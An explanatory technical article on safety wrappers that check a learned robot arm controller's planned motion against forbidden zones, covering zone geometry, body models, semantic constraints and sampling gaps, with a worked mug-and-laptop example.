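# Checking a learned robot controller's planned motion against forbidden zones, and choosing a safe alternative

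## What a safety wrapper does between the policy and the motors

A safety wrapper, also called a safety filter or safety shield, is software between a robot's learned controller and its motors. Many times a second, it predicts where the controller's proposed motion would take the robot, then either lets that motion through or runs an alternative. Here, it must keep the robot out of certain regions of space.

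Suppose a robot arm with seven joints, at the edge of a table, picks up mugs on the right and carries them to a rack on the left, with an open laptop in between. An engineer draws a box around the laptop in the robot's software to mark a forbidden zone, a region that no part of the robot or its load may enter. Positions are measured in metres from the base of the arm, with x pointing away across the table, y to the left and z upwards. The zone runs from 0.40 to 0.70 in x, from 0.10 to 0.30 in y, and from the table top at 0 to 0.40 in z.

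A learned policy steers the arm. A learned policy is any controller that turns observations into robot actions and was trained from demonstrations or by trial and error, instead of following hand-written rules. Many current ones are vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and return movements. They usually return several movements at once, called an action chunk. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the policy outputs H actions, the robot runs the first h of them for a time Δt each, and the policy then outputs a new chunk based on a fresh observation. With H = 16, h = 8 and Δt = 0.1 seconds, the mug arm gets a new chunk every 0.8 seconds.

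An action can take various forms. Römer and colleagues use small changes to the joint angles. The full list of joint angles, seven numbers for this arm, is its configuration, and it fixes the pose of the whole robot. Starting from the measured configuration q(0), the software adds up the changes:

q̂₀ = q(0),  q̂ᵢ₊₁ = q̂ᵢ + Δq̂ᵢ

Each q̂ᵢ is a waypoint, one of the separate positions that describe the motion. From a waypoint, a standard calculation called forward kinematics gives the location of any chosen point on the arm, such as the centre of the gripper. The path is the curve through the waypoints, and the trajectory is the path with its timing.

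### One cycle

The wrapper converts the policy's proposed chunk into a predicted motion, tests that motion against the forbidden zones, and sends the motors either the proposal or a replacement. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) represents this process as one operator, a_S = S(s, a), where s is the robot's current observation together with its instruction, a is the policy's action, and a_S is the action that reaches the robot. If a is acceptable, a_S equals a.

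In the system that Römer and colleagues built, the wrapper runs up to a thousand times a second, while the policy runs more slowly. At each step, the wrapper measures the surrounding objects again and repeats the test. For the mug arm, that would mean some 800 tests during a single run of eight actions. A chunk that passed at the start can therefore still fail halfway, for instance because a hand has moved over the table. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) argue for the faster rate in *VLPSA* because a mechanism that acts only on whole chunks responds poorly to obstacles that enter the workspace. They treat the chunk as a list of waypoints, join these with straight lines, and let a faster controller follow the resulting path subject to the safety rule.

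The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists three practical preconditions for the cycle: meeting the control deadline, having a sufficiently fresh estimate of the robot's state, and having a feasible alternative to offer. The deadline matters because even a correct verdict cannot prevent a motion the motors have already made.

### The simplest wrapper

A few lines of code are enough for a version that works some of the time:

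```
chunk     = policy(observation)
waypoints = add_up(chunk, current_configuration)

for q in waypoints:
    p = gripper_centre(q)
    if p is inside a forbidden zone:
        safe_alternative()
        return

run(waypoints)
```

Suppose the arm is at rest with a mug in the gripper, whose centre is at x = 0.55, y = −0.18, z = 0.25. The policy outputs eight steps of 5 cm straight to the left. The waypoints have y = −0.13, −0.08, −0.03, 0.02, 0.07, 0.12, 0.17 and 0.22, with x and z unchanged. The sixth, at y = 0.12, lies inside the box around the laptop. The code rejects the chunk before the arm moves, and since the arm is already at rest, the safe alternative could be to keep it there.

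Now suppose the policy outputs only the first five steps. The last waypoint is at y = 0.07, three centimetres short of the zone, and the code accepts the plan. But the code checks only a single point on the gripper, not the rest of the gripper, the elbow or the forearm. If the gripper extends 5 cm to either side of its centre, one finger is 2 cm inside the zone, and the mug may stick out further. Wilkinson and colleagues stress that even enforcing a rule at many points on the arm does not by itself protect the surface between them, and that points must be added when the gripper closes on an object, because the object is then part of what can collide.

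The code also doesn't check the motion between waypoints. The gripper travels 5 cm from one waypoint to the next, so it can pass undetected through a thin forbidden zone that lies between them. This is called tunnelling.

The real motion also differs from the plan, because motors follow their commands with some error and measurements arrive late. The gripper in the example moves at half a metre per second, so it travels another 5 cm during a delay of a tenth of a second, which is more than the gap that passed the code's check. Römer and colleagues must assume limits on the tracking error, the measurement error and the speed of other objects to prove anything about their wrapper.

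`safe_alternative()` still has to be defined. Standing still works if the arm is already at rest. If it is moving, someone has to check in advance that it has room to brake, and stopping leaves the mug undelivered. The wrapper could instead bend the proposed action slightly, plan a way around the box, or hand control to a different program. These choices differ greatly in how much they disrupt the task.

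### Why the rule sits outside the policy

The robot needs a wrapper, even though relying on training alone would be simpler. Training the policy to avoid the laptop helps, but it cannot guarantee that the robot will follow the rule.

A policy that learns by imitation approximates the distribution of actions that human demonstrators took in each situation. If no demonstrator ever reached across the laptop, the policy will seldom do so in situations like the recorded ones. But training doesn't make the probability zero, and if somebody puts the laptop on the table after the recordings, the demonstrations don't include it at all. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that such a policy has no input that represents free space. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes the same weakness in vision-language-action models, which aren't guaranteed to avoid hitting objects that play no part in the task.

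Reinforcement learning can penalize collisions and expose the policy to many dangerous scenes. Huang and colleagues grant that this makes the policy safer, but object that it provides no hard constraint once the robot meets conditions outside its training scenarios. Even within those scenarios, the common mathematical formulation, the constrained Markov decision process, limits the average cost over many runs, so an occasional run can still pass through a forbidden zone.

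On SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark, Wilkinson and colleagues found that the vision-language-action model π0.5 avoided collisions in 23.1 percent of cases on its own and in 91.2 percent with their wrapper. Huang and colleagues measured how often a real Franka arm completed its task without a collision. Policies with ordinary training and no wrapper managed 0 percent; a wrapper together with more varied demonstrations brought the figure up to 90 percent. The policies without a wrapper did not find a detour on their own, but the researchers had deliberately placed obstacles across the arm's usual path, so the result is a poor guide to how often such policies would collide with something in ordinary use.

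Putting the check outside the policy is also not enough if the check is itself learned. *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026) keeps a trained policy frozen and adds a second neural network, a critic, that estimates the risk of each action. Low-risk actions pass, moderate-risk actions get a small correction, and at high risk a recovery controller takes over. In a reaching task with a simulated Panda arm, the share of runs with a collision fell from 0.70 to 0.00. In a medium-sized maze it fell only from 0.587 to 0.290, and in a large one from 0.653 to 0.413. Even zero collisions in 100 runs, as in the reaching task, is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 3 percent. A learned critic therefore also makes violations rarer without ruling them out. The geometric test in the code above is crude, but an engineer can read it, find its four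 gaps and close them one by one, which is hard to do with a network's weights.

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) states a further advantage of separation as a formal result. If a wrapper overrides only those actions after which safety could no longer be assured, the best policy acting through it does as well at the task as the best policy designed with safety built in. One team can then design the wrapper without knowing the task, while another trains the policy without thinking about safety.

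This result is less reassuring for the mug arm because it concerns the best policy *given* the wrapper, whereas an imitation policy is usually trained on demonstrations that people recorded without one. When the wrapper pushes the arm off its usual course, the policy faces situations it has no examples of, and both Huang and colleagues and Römer and colleagues report that task success suffers. The ideal wrapper is also impractical to compute in most cases. Hsu and colleagues put the limit of the standard numerical method at about six continuous state variables, and the mug arm alone has fourteen (seven joint angles and seven joint speeds), not counting those needed to describe the rest of the room.

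### Where the idea comes from

Engineers were backing up untrusted controllers with trusted ones well before robots ran neural networks. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, presented the Simplex architecture in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They were worried that factory operators did not dare to update their software. The usual protection, several computers voting on each output, did not help. If a minority of the computers ran the new program, the others would outvote it, and if a majority ran it, a bug in it would make the system fail. Simplex instead lets the new program control the machine while a simpler, trusted unit stands ready to take over. They demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it, and invited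 the audience to put arbitrary bugs into the control program while it was running.

Crenshaw (2008) dates Lui Sha's fuller statement of the principle, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", to 2001. Sha's favourite example is sorting a list. A fast program that nobody has been able to verify sorts the list, and a check confirms that the output is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, a slow, proven program does the sorting instead. Control is harder, because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) therefore rejects a command if the state it would lead to might be unstable, and accepts it otherwise. A wrapper around the mug arm likewise checks where a command would lead, but doesn't check whether the arm is reaching for the right mug.

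Sha's industrial example is the Boeing 777, which has an elaborate primary flight controller and a secondary one based on the older, well-understood control laws of the 747. The primary controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. Otherwise, the secondary controller may take over too late to recover the aircraft. More recent work uses learned components in the primary, untrusted role. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module also returns control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) cautions that engineers have to design a new switching rule for each system.

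The idea of forbidden zones comes from robots that people steer by hand. Abbott and Okamura, in *Virtual Fixture Architectures for Telemanipulation*, define a forbidden-region virtual fixture as a computer-generated constraint on position or force that prevents motion into forbidden regions of the workspace. The untrusted component in these systems is a person, such as a surgeon at the console of a da Vinci robot. Abbott, Marayong and Okamura (2007), in *Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation*, distinguish two ways to build such a fixture. A virtual wall pushes back like a spring, in proportion to how far the tool has entered the region, so the tool must enter slightly before the wall has any effect. The other way, which suits stiff robots that move only on command, is never to command motion into the region. They describe an early version by Park and colleagues for remotely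 operated arms, in which the arm follows an imaginary point, and the point follows the operator's hand everywhere except into the forbidden region. This system accepts or replaces the operator's motion, as a safety wrapper does with a learned policy's.

Hsu and colleagues grouped these lines of work and several others under the general idea of a safety filter, an automatic process that monitors a running robot and changes its intended action when necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. In their account, a filter has a monitor, a way of intervening, and a fallback strategy that informs both. The failure set contains the states that the robot must never reach. For the mug arm, these are all the states in which any part of the arm or the mug is inside the box.

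They also distinguish being outside the failure set from being safe, which the simple code does not. A drone that has not yet hit anything is unsafe if it is flying at a wall too fast to turn away. Suppose the mug arm's gripper moves towards the box at v = 0.5 metres per second and can brake at a = 5 metres per second squared. It needs v²/2a = 0.025 metres, or 2.5 cm, to stop. If the clearance, the shortest distance between the robot's body and the zone, is 1 cm, the arm will enter the box whatever the wrapper does next, even though every point of the arm is still outside it. The monitor therefore has to check whether the fallback would still work after the proposed action, and refuse the action if it would not.

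## Describing the forbidden zone and the robot's body

To check whether the mug arm can still brake before it reaches the laptop, the wrapper has to compute the clearance, which requires geometric models of the zone and the arm. Neither model will match the real object exactly. The wrapper will reject some safe motions if a model is too large (false rejection) and accept some motions that hit the laptop if it is too small (false acceptance).

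### Zone shapes

The simplest test checks whether a single point p = (x, y, z), such as the centre of the gripper, lies inside the zone.

| Shape | p is inside if | Accuracy and time |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space (one side of a plane) | n·p ≤ k, with n the plane's direction and k its offset | One line of arithmetic; exact for walls and table tops |
| Box | x, y and z each lie between the box's limits | Six comparisons; wastes space around round or slanted objects |
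| Polygon on the floor plan, extended upwards | a ray from (x, y) crosses the edges an odd number of times, and z is in range | Fits L-shaped areas; time grows with the number of edges |
| Sphere | ‖p − c‖ ≤ r | Very fast; poor for flat or long objects |
| Ellipsoid | (p − c)ᵀA(p − c) ≤ 1, where the matrix A sets the axes | Fast and smooth; bulges beyond flat faces |
| Mesh of triangles | a ray from p crosses the surface an odd number of times | Closest fit; needs a surface without holes, and time grows with the number of triangles |
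| Voxel grid (small cubes) | the cell around p counts as occupied | One lookup; accurate to about one cell, but expensive to keep up to date |

An ellipsoid fits the laptop zone badly. The smallest ellipsoid around a box has about 2.7 times the box's volume, and its semi-axes are √3 times the box's half-widths. Here it would rise 15 cm above the top of the box and stick out 7 cm towards the mugs. *VLSA* (2025) still describes both the gripper assembly and the obstacles as ellipsoids because its correction method needs a smooth function. Wilkinson and colleagues object that a single ellipsoid around an object with hollows can leave the robot with no permitted motion.

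Voxel grids can represent any shape, but halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by eight. For a cube of space 2.4 metres wide, Wilkinson and colleagues needed 6.5 milliseconds per update with 3 cm cells, 262 milliseconds with 1 cm cells and more than two seconds with half-centimetre cells. Most of that time goes into computing a safety function over the whole grid, which takes far more computation than a lookup. They chose 3 cm cells for the workspace and 1 cm cells for a small region around the task, which took 8.5 milliseconds per update. A coarse cell counts as occupied if any fine cell inside it does, so the coarse grid tends to overestimate the occupied space.

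### Signed distance

The signed distance d(p) is the distance from p to the surface of the zone, positive outside and negative inside. For a box with centre c and half-widths h, the software first computes u = |p − c| − h, coordinate by coordinate. Then

d(p) = ‖max(u, 0)‖ + min(max(u_x, u_y, u_z), 0)

The first term is the distance for points outside the box, and the second is the depth for points inside it. The laptop zone has c = (0.55, 0.20, 0.20) and h = (0.15, 0.10, 0.20). At the fifth waypoint, (0.55, 0.07, 0.25), u is (−0.15, 0.03, −0.15), so d is 0.03, or 3 cm. At the sixth, (0.55, 0.12, 0.25), d is −0.02.

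The distance between the gripper and the zone gives the wrapper more information than a yes-or-no test, which returns "outside" at both 3 cm and 30 cm. When the gripper is 3 cm away, the wrapper can compare that distance with the 2.5 cm the gripper needs to brake. It can also rule out a collision for the next 3 cm of travel in any direction. The direction in which the distance grows fastest points away from the zone, so the wrapper can use it to correct an action instead of refusing it.

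The signed distance has kinks halfway between obstacles, where the direction away from the nearest obstacle reverses. Wilkinson and colleagues instead solve Poisson's equation, a differential equation, for a function that is zero on every obstacle surface and changes smoothly in the free space between obstacles. Its value no longer measures distance, but it still falls to zero as the robot approaches an obstacle.

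### Growing the zone by the size of the robot

So far the gripper has been a point. Suppose instead that it fills a ball of radius r = 5 cm around its centre. The ball touches the zone exactly when its centre comes within 5 cm of it, so the wrapper can grow the zone by 5 cm and keep testing the centre alone. The grown zone is the Minkowski sum of the zone Z and the ball B, which contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other:

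Z ⊕ B = { z + b : z in Z, b in B }

For the laptop, the limits become 0.35 to 0.75 in x and 0.05 to 0.35 in y, with the top at 0.45. The fifth waypoint, at y = 0.07, is now 2 cm inside the limits, so the wrapper rejects the plan that the simple code accepted. The fourth waypoint, at y = 0.02, passes because it is 3 cm outside them.

The true sum has rounded edges, so moving the six faces outwards and leaving the edges sharp makes the zone too large. For example, the point (0.74, 0.06, 0.25) lies inside the sharp-edged version, but it is 4 cm from the original box in both x and y, or 5.7 cm in a straight line. A gripper there is clear of the zone, and a check against the sharp-edged version would reject it unnecessarily. Testing d(p) < r gives the right answer with no extra work.

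A body that isn't round is harder to check because the set of positions where it meets the zone changes each time the gripper turns. A body at position p meets the zone when p lies in Z ⊕ (−B), where −B is the body mirrored through its own centre. The Gilbert-Johnson-Keerthi algorithm avoids building this set. *High Precision Real Time Collision Detection* (2020) describes the steps for two convex shapes, meaning shapes without dents. Subtracting every point of one shape from every point of the other gives a set that contains the origin exactly when the shapes overlap. The algorithm joins a few points of that set into a line, triangle or tetrahedron, and keeps exchanging points to get closer to the origin. If the tetrahedron encloses the origin, the shapes intersect. If the algorithm can get no closer, the remaining distance to the origin is the shortest distance between the shapes. An open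 laptop has a dent, so it has to be split into two convex pieces, the keyboard and the screen.

This is fast enough for a wrapper. *A Ray Intersection Algorithm for Fast Growth Distance Computation Between Convex Sets* (2026) compares several methods for computing a related measure, the factor by which two shapes must grow before they touch. For curved shapes, the median times were between about 2 and 8 microseconds. At 8 microseconds each, a hundred pairs of shapes would take 0.8 milliseconds. A wrapper that runs a thousand times a second would then have 0.2 milliseconds left in each cycle for everything else.

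### From the gripper to the whole arm

Each joint of an arm turns everything beyond it. Forward kinematics represents each joint and the link after it as a matrix Tᵢ(qᵢ) that rotates by the joint angle qᵢ and shifts by the length of the link. For a seven-joint arm, the product T₁(q₁)T₂(q₂)…T₇(q₇) gives the position and orientation of the gripper. Stopping the product early gives the position and orientation of a link closer to the base, such as the forearm, so that link can be checked in the same way.

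A simplified arm shows why that check is needed. Its shoulder sits 0.30 metres above the table, the upper arm is 0.40 metres long, and the forearm measures 0.55 metres up to the centre of the gripper. The base has turned 15 degrees to the left, the upper arm points 30 degrees upwards and the forearm 30 degrees downwards. The gripper is then at

x = (0.40 cos 30° + 0.55 cos 30°) cos 15° = 0.79
y = (0.40 cos 30° + 0.55 cos 30°) sin 15° = 0.21
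z = 0.30 + 0.40 sin 30° − 0.55 sin 30° = 0.23

The gripper is behind the laptop, 9 cm from the zone, and a 5 cm ball around it is also clear. But the middle of the forearm, at (0.56, 0.15, 0.36), is inside the box, almost 4 cm below its top. The real mug arm also has seven joints, so it can swing its elbow sideways while the gripper stays still, and a check of the gripper gives the same result throughout.

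The usual method is to cover each link with spheres and require d(cⱼ) > rⱼ for every sphere, where d(cⱼ) is the distance from the sphere's centre cⱼ to the forbidden zone and rⱼ is its radius. If the forearm is a cylinder with a radius of 6 cm, five equal spheres in a row need a radius of 8.1 cm to cover it, and ten need 6.6 cm. A capsule, which is all the space within a fixed distance of a line segment, covers the cylinder with no bulge at the sides, but the software must then find the distance from the zone to a whole segment instead of to single points.

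Coumar, Chang and colleagues (2025) automated the sphere covering in *foam*. Their software starts from the manufacturer's mesh, which can include details as small as screw holes and often isn't closed, so it has no clear inside or outside. The software closes, simplifies and smooths the surface, then fits the spheres. They produced versions of the Franka Panda arm with between 11 and 316 spheres. A hand-made model with 59 spheres, which they used for comparison, was visibly smaller than the real arm, so a wrapper using it would accept some collisions. In two common simulators, yes-or-no collision tests with spheres took about as long as with the original mesh, but distance queries became much faster; with one collision library the speed-up reached about a hundredfold. Because the smoothing changes the mesh before any sphere is fitted, an engineer who needs a guarantee should still compare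 the spheres with the original surface. *MorphIt* (2025) notes that some sphere models leave parts of the body uncovered on purpose.

Wilkinson and colleagues instead use points on the surface of the arm, with every part of the surface within a distance ε of at least one point. They grow the obstacles by ε, so if all the points stay out of the grown obstacles, the whole surface stays out of the real ones.

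The checks must also cover any object the robot is holding, such as a mug. Once the gripper closes, Wilkinson and colleagues enclose the object in a bounding volume that moves with the gripper and cover the volume with points at the same spacing. Leaving out these extra points lowered the rate of collision avoidance on SafeLIBERO from 91.2 to 76.7 percent. Their rerun of the *VLSA* filter, which protects only the gripper, reached 73.0 percent. The small difference between 76.7 and 73.0 percent is a poor measure of how much protecting the rest of the arm matters. Wilkinson and colleagues say the benchmark's obstacles mostly threaten the gripper and what it holds, and the two filters also differ in other ways.

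It is easy to neglect the spacing of the points tested on the robot's body. In *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) enclose the tool in a box and, during training, record a violation if any of the box's eight corners comes within 2.5 cm of an obstacle. Their larger box is 35 cm long, so the middle of a long edge is 17.5 cm from the nearest corner, and a thin post could enter the box there without coming near a tested corner.

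### Where zones come from

An engineer can type in the limits of a zone, as with the laptop. This works well for walls, machines and anything else that stays bolted down, but if the laptop moves, the zone does not move with it.

Cameras and laser scanners can build the zones from what is on the table. In the system of Wilkinson and colleagues, every reading from a surface raises the estimated probability that the map cell there is occupied, and every ray that passes through a cell lowers it. The sensors also detect the arm, and the robot would try to avoid its own body if the arm stayed in the map, so the system discards readings close to the arm's modelled surface. Lee and colleagues found that such filtering can also delete the points of a real obstacle when the arm is near it, which led to collisions in their simulations.

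A camera also records only the side of an object that faces it. Lee and colleagues compared controllers that knew the true shape of a stationary obstacle with controllers that wrapped a convex hull around the visible points. A standard repulsion method given the true shape reached the goal in all 50 trials. With the hull, it reached the goal in 54 percent of trials and collided in 16 percent, because the hull was too small.

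Whether the robot arm can safely carry a mug over the laptop depends on the mug's contents as well as on geometry. A height of 45 cm above the table is fine if the mug is empty, but no height is safe if it is full.

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2025), derive safety rules from what the objects in a scene are. They first record 50 to 200 colour and depth images of the scene, split them into objects and label each object from a fixed list of categories. They then give a language model, GPT-4o, the names of the object in the gripper and one object in the scene, and it returns whether a certain spatial relationship between them is unsafe. For example, holding a cup of water above a laptop is classed as unsafe, but holding a dry sponge there is not. The researchers repeat each query and take a majority vote. Further queries determine whether the robot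 should be more cautious near the object and whether it may tilt what it carries.

To turn "above the laptop" into a zone, the software copies the laptop's measured points, moves the copy up beyond the robot's reach, and fits a superquadric around both sets. A superquadric is a smooth shape, an ellipsoid with adjustable exponents that can make it almost as square as a box. The gripper may not enter the resulting column over the laptop. Caution lowers the speed at which the gripper may approach the boundary; in one demonstration, the permitted rate fell to a quarter. The rule against tilting penalizes rotation without forbidding it, and the median rotation speed fell by 75 percent.

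On a test set of more than 50 constraints, the model found 99 percent of the constraints it should have found, but only 60 percent of those it proposed were correct. When asked for all of them in one prompt, it found 78 percent, and only 29 percent of its proposals were correct. For a safety wrapper, extra constraints are better than missing ones, because an unnecessary zone causes a detour, while a missing one can let the robot damage a laptop. However, the researchers kept adjusting the prompt until it did well enough on their validation data, so the figures may overstate the model's accuracy.

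People then steered a real Franka arm through 40 trajectories for each of three set-ups. With a cup of water in a scene with a laptop and books, the robot violated some constraint 59 percent of the time without a filter, 42 percent with a filter for collisions only, and never with the semantic filter. With a dry sponge in a scene with books, the collision filter alone prevented all violations. The semantic filter had no violations in any combination. This is good evidence that the filter enforces its constraints, but it doesn't show that the constraints are right, because the language model that supplied them also determined what counted as a violation. The filter also worked on learned policies in a kitchen, where it stopped a robot from putting a metal cup into a microwave.

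The formulas of Brunke and colleagues apply the semantic zone to a single point on the gripper, so a wide tray could hang over the laptop while that point is beside it. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) instead test the corners, face centres and centre of a box around the carried object. They also give the model an image of the scene, whereas Brunke and colleagues provide only labels. Their model can refuse tasks that no path could make safe, such as putting a fork in a toaster.

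The researchers' real robot carried coffee to a spot next to a laptop without crossing the laptop in five out of five runs, compared with one in five for plain obstacle avoidance. In simulation, it succeeded in 60 percent of runs. The researchers also had each model report hazards by filling in a fixed form, which stopped GPT-4o from refusing harmless tasks and cut its share of missed hazards from 25 to 7.5 percent. But four of the seven models missed a larger share of hazards with the form, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 0.7 to 23.6 percent. GPT-6 missed 3.8 percent.

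The width of a forbidden zone can also depend on what the obstacle is. In *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026), a mobile robot left 0.4 metres more space around a person than around a harmless object with the same geometry.

### Hazards without a simple shape

Some failures can't be described as a region of space, the way a column over a laptop can. Whether an open bag of sweets spills, for example, depends on how the robot grips the bag, how fast it pulls and how the contents slide. For such failures, *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces the signed distance with a function learned from labelled images.

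Their method uses a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers z, the latent state, and predicts the next latent state z′ for any action a. People mark the recorded images in which sweets have spilled. A classifier learns from these labels to compute ℓ(z), which should be negative after a spill and positive otherwise. The filter then needs to find the states in which nothing has spilled yet but a spill is unavoidable. For this it uses a value V with

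V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

If V(z) is negative, either the sweets are already on the table or every available action will put them there. The equation involves too many numbers to solve exactly, so reinforcement learning inside the world model is used to approximate V. When the robot runs, the filter predicts z′ for the proposed action. If V(z′) is above a small threshold, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes the action that its learned safety policy rates as safest.

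Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,300 recordings with a real arm and a bag of Skittles, of which 1,000 showed random movements and 150 showed deliberate spills. They then applied the filter to a policy that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. The policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and three of those 4 spills lost a single sweet. A policy with a good grip performed as well with the filter as without it. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, whose paper was stiffer. They state that their implementation has no formal assurances, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the value can add up. A box is the better choice for the laptop because a box is sufficient there.

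A new constraint also requires a new value function. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) instead gives the filter the constraint as a sentence, so the same filter can, for example, avoid a different subset of objects each time.

### Lifting a zone for part of the task

The robot arm must stay clear of everything on the table, but it must also pick up a mug. A permanent forbidden zone around the mug would prevent the gripper from ever closing on it.

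Lee and colleagues solve this with two modes. In Protective mode, neither the arm nor the tool may touch anything. In Engage mode, only the tool may make contact. The system uses Engage mode when its grasp planner has found a way to hold the object, and Protective mode otherwise.

Wilkinson and colleagues use an object detector to draw one box around the object to be picked up, such as a mug, and another around its destination, then clear both boxes from the obstacle map. This also removes protection from anything else in the boxes, such as the fingers of a person reaching for the mug. When the gripper closes, the model of the robot's body expands to include the mug, which is still on the table, so the model starts in collision. The guarantee applies only after the mug has been lifted clear of the table. Until then, the filter can only push the robot towards the permitted space.

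The exemption has to match the policy's current goal. In the benchmark runs, the filter sometimes pushed the robot off its path, and the policy then reached for a different object, which the filter blocked it from touching. On tasks that vary the target object, the success rate fell from 49.5 to 39.0 percent, but the rate of success without a collision rose from 20.8 to 38.2 percent. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* makes the change of phase part of the constraint. In a task where a robot stacks coloured blocks, the sentence stating the constraint names the next block to grasp, and the researchers place the blocks so that the nearest one is always the wrong one to grasp.

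### Missed and misplaced zones

Any proof about a wrapper applies to the models of the robot and the obstacle, not to the physical objects. If the wrapper keeps the modeled body out of the forbidden zone, the real robot will also stay clear of the real obstacle, as long as the body model contains the whole robot and the zone contains the whole obstacle. If either model leaves part of its object out, no later step can make up for it.

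Suppose the right edge of the laptop is at y = 0.12, 2 cm inside its box, and somebody pushes the laptop 10 cm towards the mugs, moving the edge to y = 0.02. The wrapper still lets the centre of the gripper advance to y = 0.05, where the fingers reach y = 0.10, and reports no violation even though the gripper is 8 cm into the laptop. Enlarging the zone by the largest expected position error protects against small shifts, but it doesn't protect objects that have no zone.

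Even with noise-free simulated cameras, Wilkinson and colleagues had collisions in 8.8 percent of runs, although a filter that covers the whole body and the whole scene should in principle allow none. They attribute the collisions to obstacles that were never in any camera's view, objects that slipped in the gripper, and a flaw in how the simulator handles contact. A stricter map would count every cell as occupied until sensor data showed it was empty. The arm would then avoid stationary objects hidden behind the laptop screen, but it could not reach behind the screen until that space had been in a camera's view.

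## Why testing sampled points misses collisions

Even with complete models of the laptop and the arm, the wrapper still has to choose when during the motion to compare them. The simple loop compares them only at the waypoints. The arm passes through infinitely many configurations between two waypoints, so no finite number of tests can cover them all. The farther the arm moves between tests, the more the wrapper can miss.

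### Passing through a zone and clipping its corner

Suppose the engineer replaces the large box around the laptop with a tighter zone around its raised screen, 50 mm thick, from y = 0.20 to y = 0.25. The gripper moves left at 1.5 metres per second and the policy supplies ten waypoints a second, so the waypoints are 150 mm apart. If two of them fall at y = 0.15 and y = 0.30, each is 50 mm clear of the zone, and the wrapper accepts a motion that passes through the screen.

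The wrapper detects a crossing only if a waypoint happens to fall inside the zone. If the waypoints are spaced s apart and are equally likely to fall anywhere along the line, the probability of this is w/s for a zone of thickness w, as long as w is smaller than s. Here that is one third, so the wrapper misses two out of three crossings. At 30 waypoints a second the gap shrinks to 50 mm, and every straight crossing puts a waypoint inside the zone or exactly on its faces. But if the engineer makes the zone 5 mm thick, like a real screen, the wrapper misses nine out of ten crossings even at 30 Hz.

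Enlarging the zone to account for the gripper's size helps a little. Adding a gripper radius of 5 cm to each side of the 50 mm zone makes it 150 mm thick, which is just enough to keep the 10 Hz waypoints from skipping over it. With a thin tool whose tip fits in a sphere of 1 cm radius, the zone is only 70 mm thick, and the wrapper again misses more than half of the crossings.

Even when a zone is thick, testing sampled points can miss a collision if the path cuts across a corner. The original box around the laptop has a corner at x = 0.40, y = 0.10. Suppose the gripper is again a point, and it moves around this corner from (0.37, 0.17) to (0.47, 0.07) at a height of 0.25. Both positions are 30 mm outside the box, and they are 141 mm apart. The straight line between them enters the box after 30 percent of the distance and leaves it after 70 percent. Halfway along, the gripper is 20 mm inside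 the box.

In the worst case, the two samples lie on the two faces of a right-angled corner and the line between them runs at 45 degrees to both faces. The gripter then reaches s/(2√2) into the zone, which is 53 mm at 10 Hz and 18 mm at 30 Hz. Sampling faster prevents the gripper from passing straight through a zone undetected once the gap between samples is smaller than the thinnest zone, but it only reduces how deeply the gripper can cut a corner.

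### The half-gap rule

A margin can cover both failures. Suppose two neighbouring samples are at most s apart, measured along the path. Any point of the path between them is then at most s/2 from the nearer one. The clearance can't fall by more than the distance travelled, so

clearance at any point ≥ clearance at the nearest sample − s/2

If the clearance at every sample is more than s/2, half the distance travelled between samples, then it is positive everywhere on the path. At 1.5 metres per second, this requires more than 75 mm of clearance when sampling at 10 Hz and more than 25 mm at 30 Hz.

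Lee and Kim (2025), in *ART-TEB*, use a more flexible version for mobile robots. Let d₁ and d₂ be the clearances at the two ends of a segment of length ℓ. After travelling a distance u, the robot has a clearance of at least d₁ − u, and also of at least d₂ − (ℓ − u). The average of these two bounds no longer contains u:

least clearance ≥ (d₁ + d₂ − ℓ)/2

The segment is therefore free if ℓ < d₁ + d₂. A sample can be close to an obstacle if its neighbour has enough clearance. For the crossing of the screen, the formula gives (50 + 50 − 150)/2 = −25 mm, which is exactly the gripper's depth at the middle of the zone. So improving the bound requires more information than two clearances and a length.

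The price is false rejection. A gripper that slides along the front of the zone at a constant 40 mm never gets any closer, but at 10 Hz the sum of the clearances is 80 mm and the segment is 150 mm long, so the wrapper refuses it. Narrow spaces suffer most, because the margin applies on both sides. A gripper 100 mm wide needs a passage slightly wider than 100 mm + s:

| Samples per second | Gap at 1.5 m/s | Margin | Narrowest passage |
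|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 mm | 75 mm | 250 mm |
| 30 | 50 mm | 25 mm | 150 mm |
| 100 | 15 mm | 7.5 mm | 115 mm |
| 1,000 | 1.5 mm | 0.75 mm | 101.5 mm |

If the free place in the mug rack is 140 mm wide, the arm can't enter it at full speed with 30 samples a second. At half a metre per second, the gap between samples falls to 17 mm and the passage is wide enough. The wrapper can also add samples between the policy's waypoints, since the tests don't have to run at the same rate as the policy.

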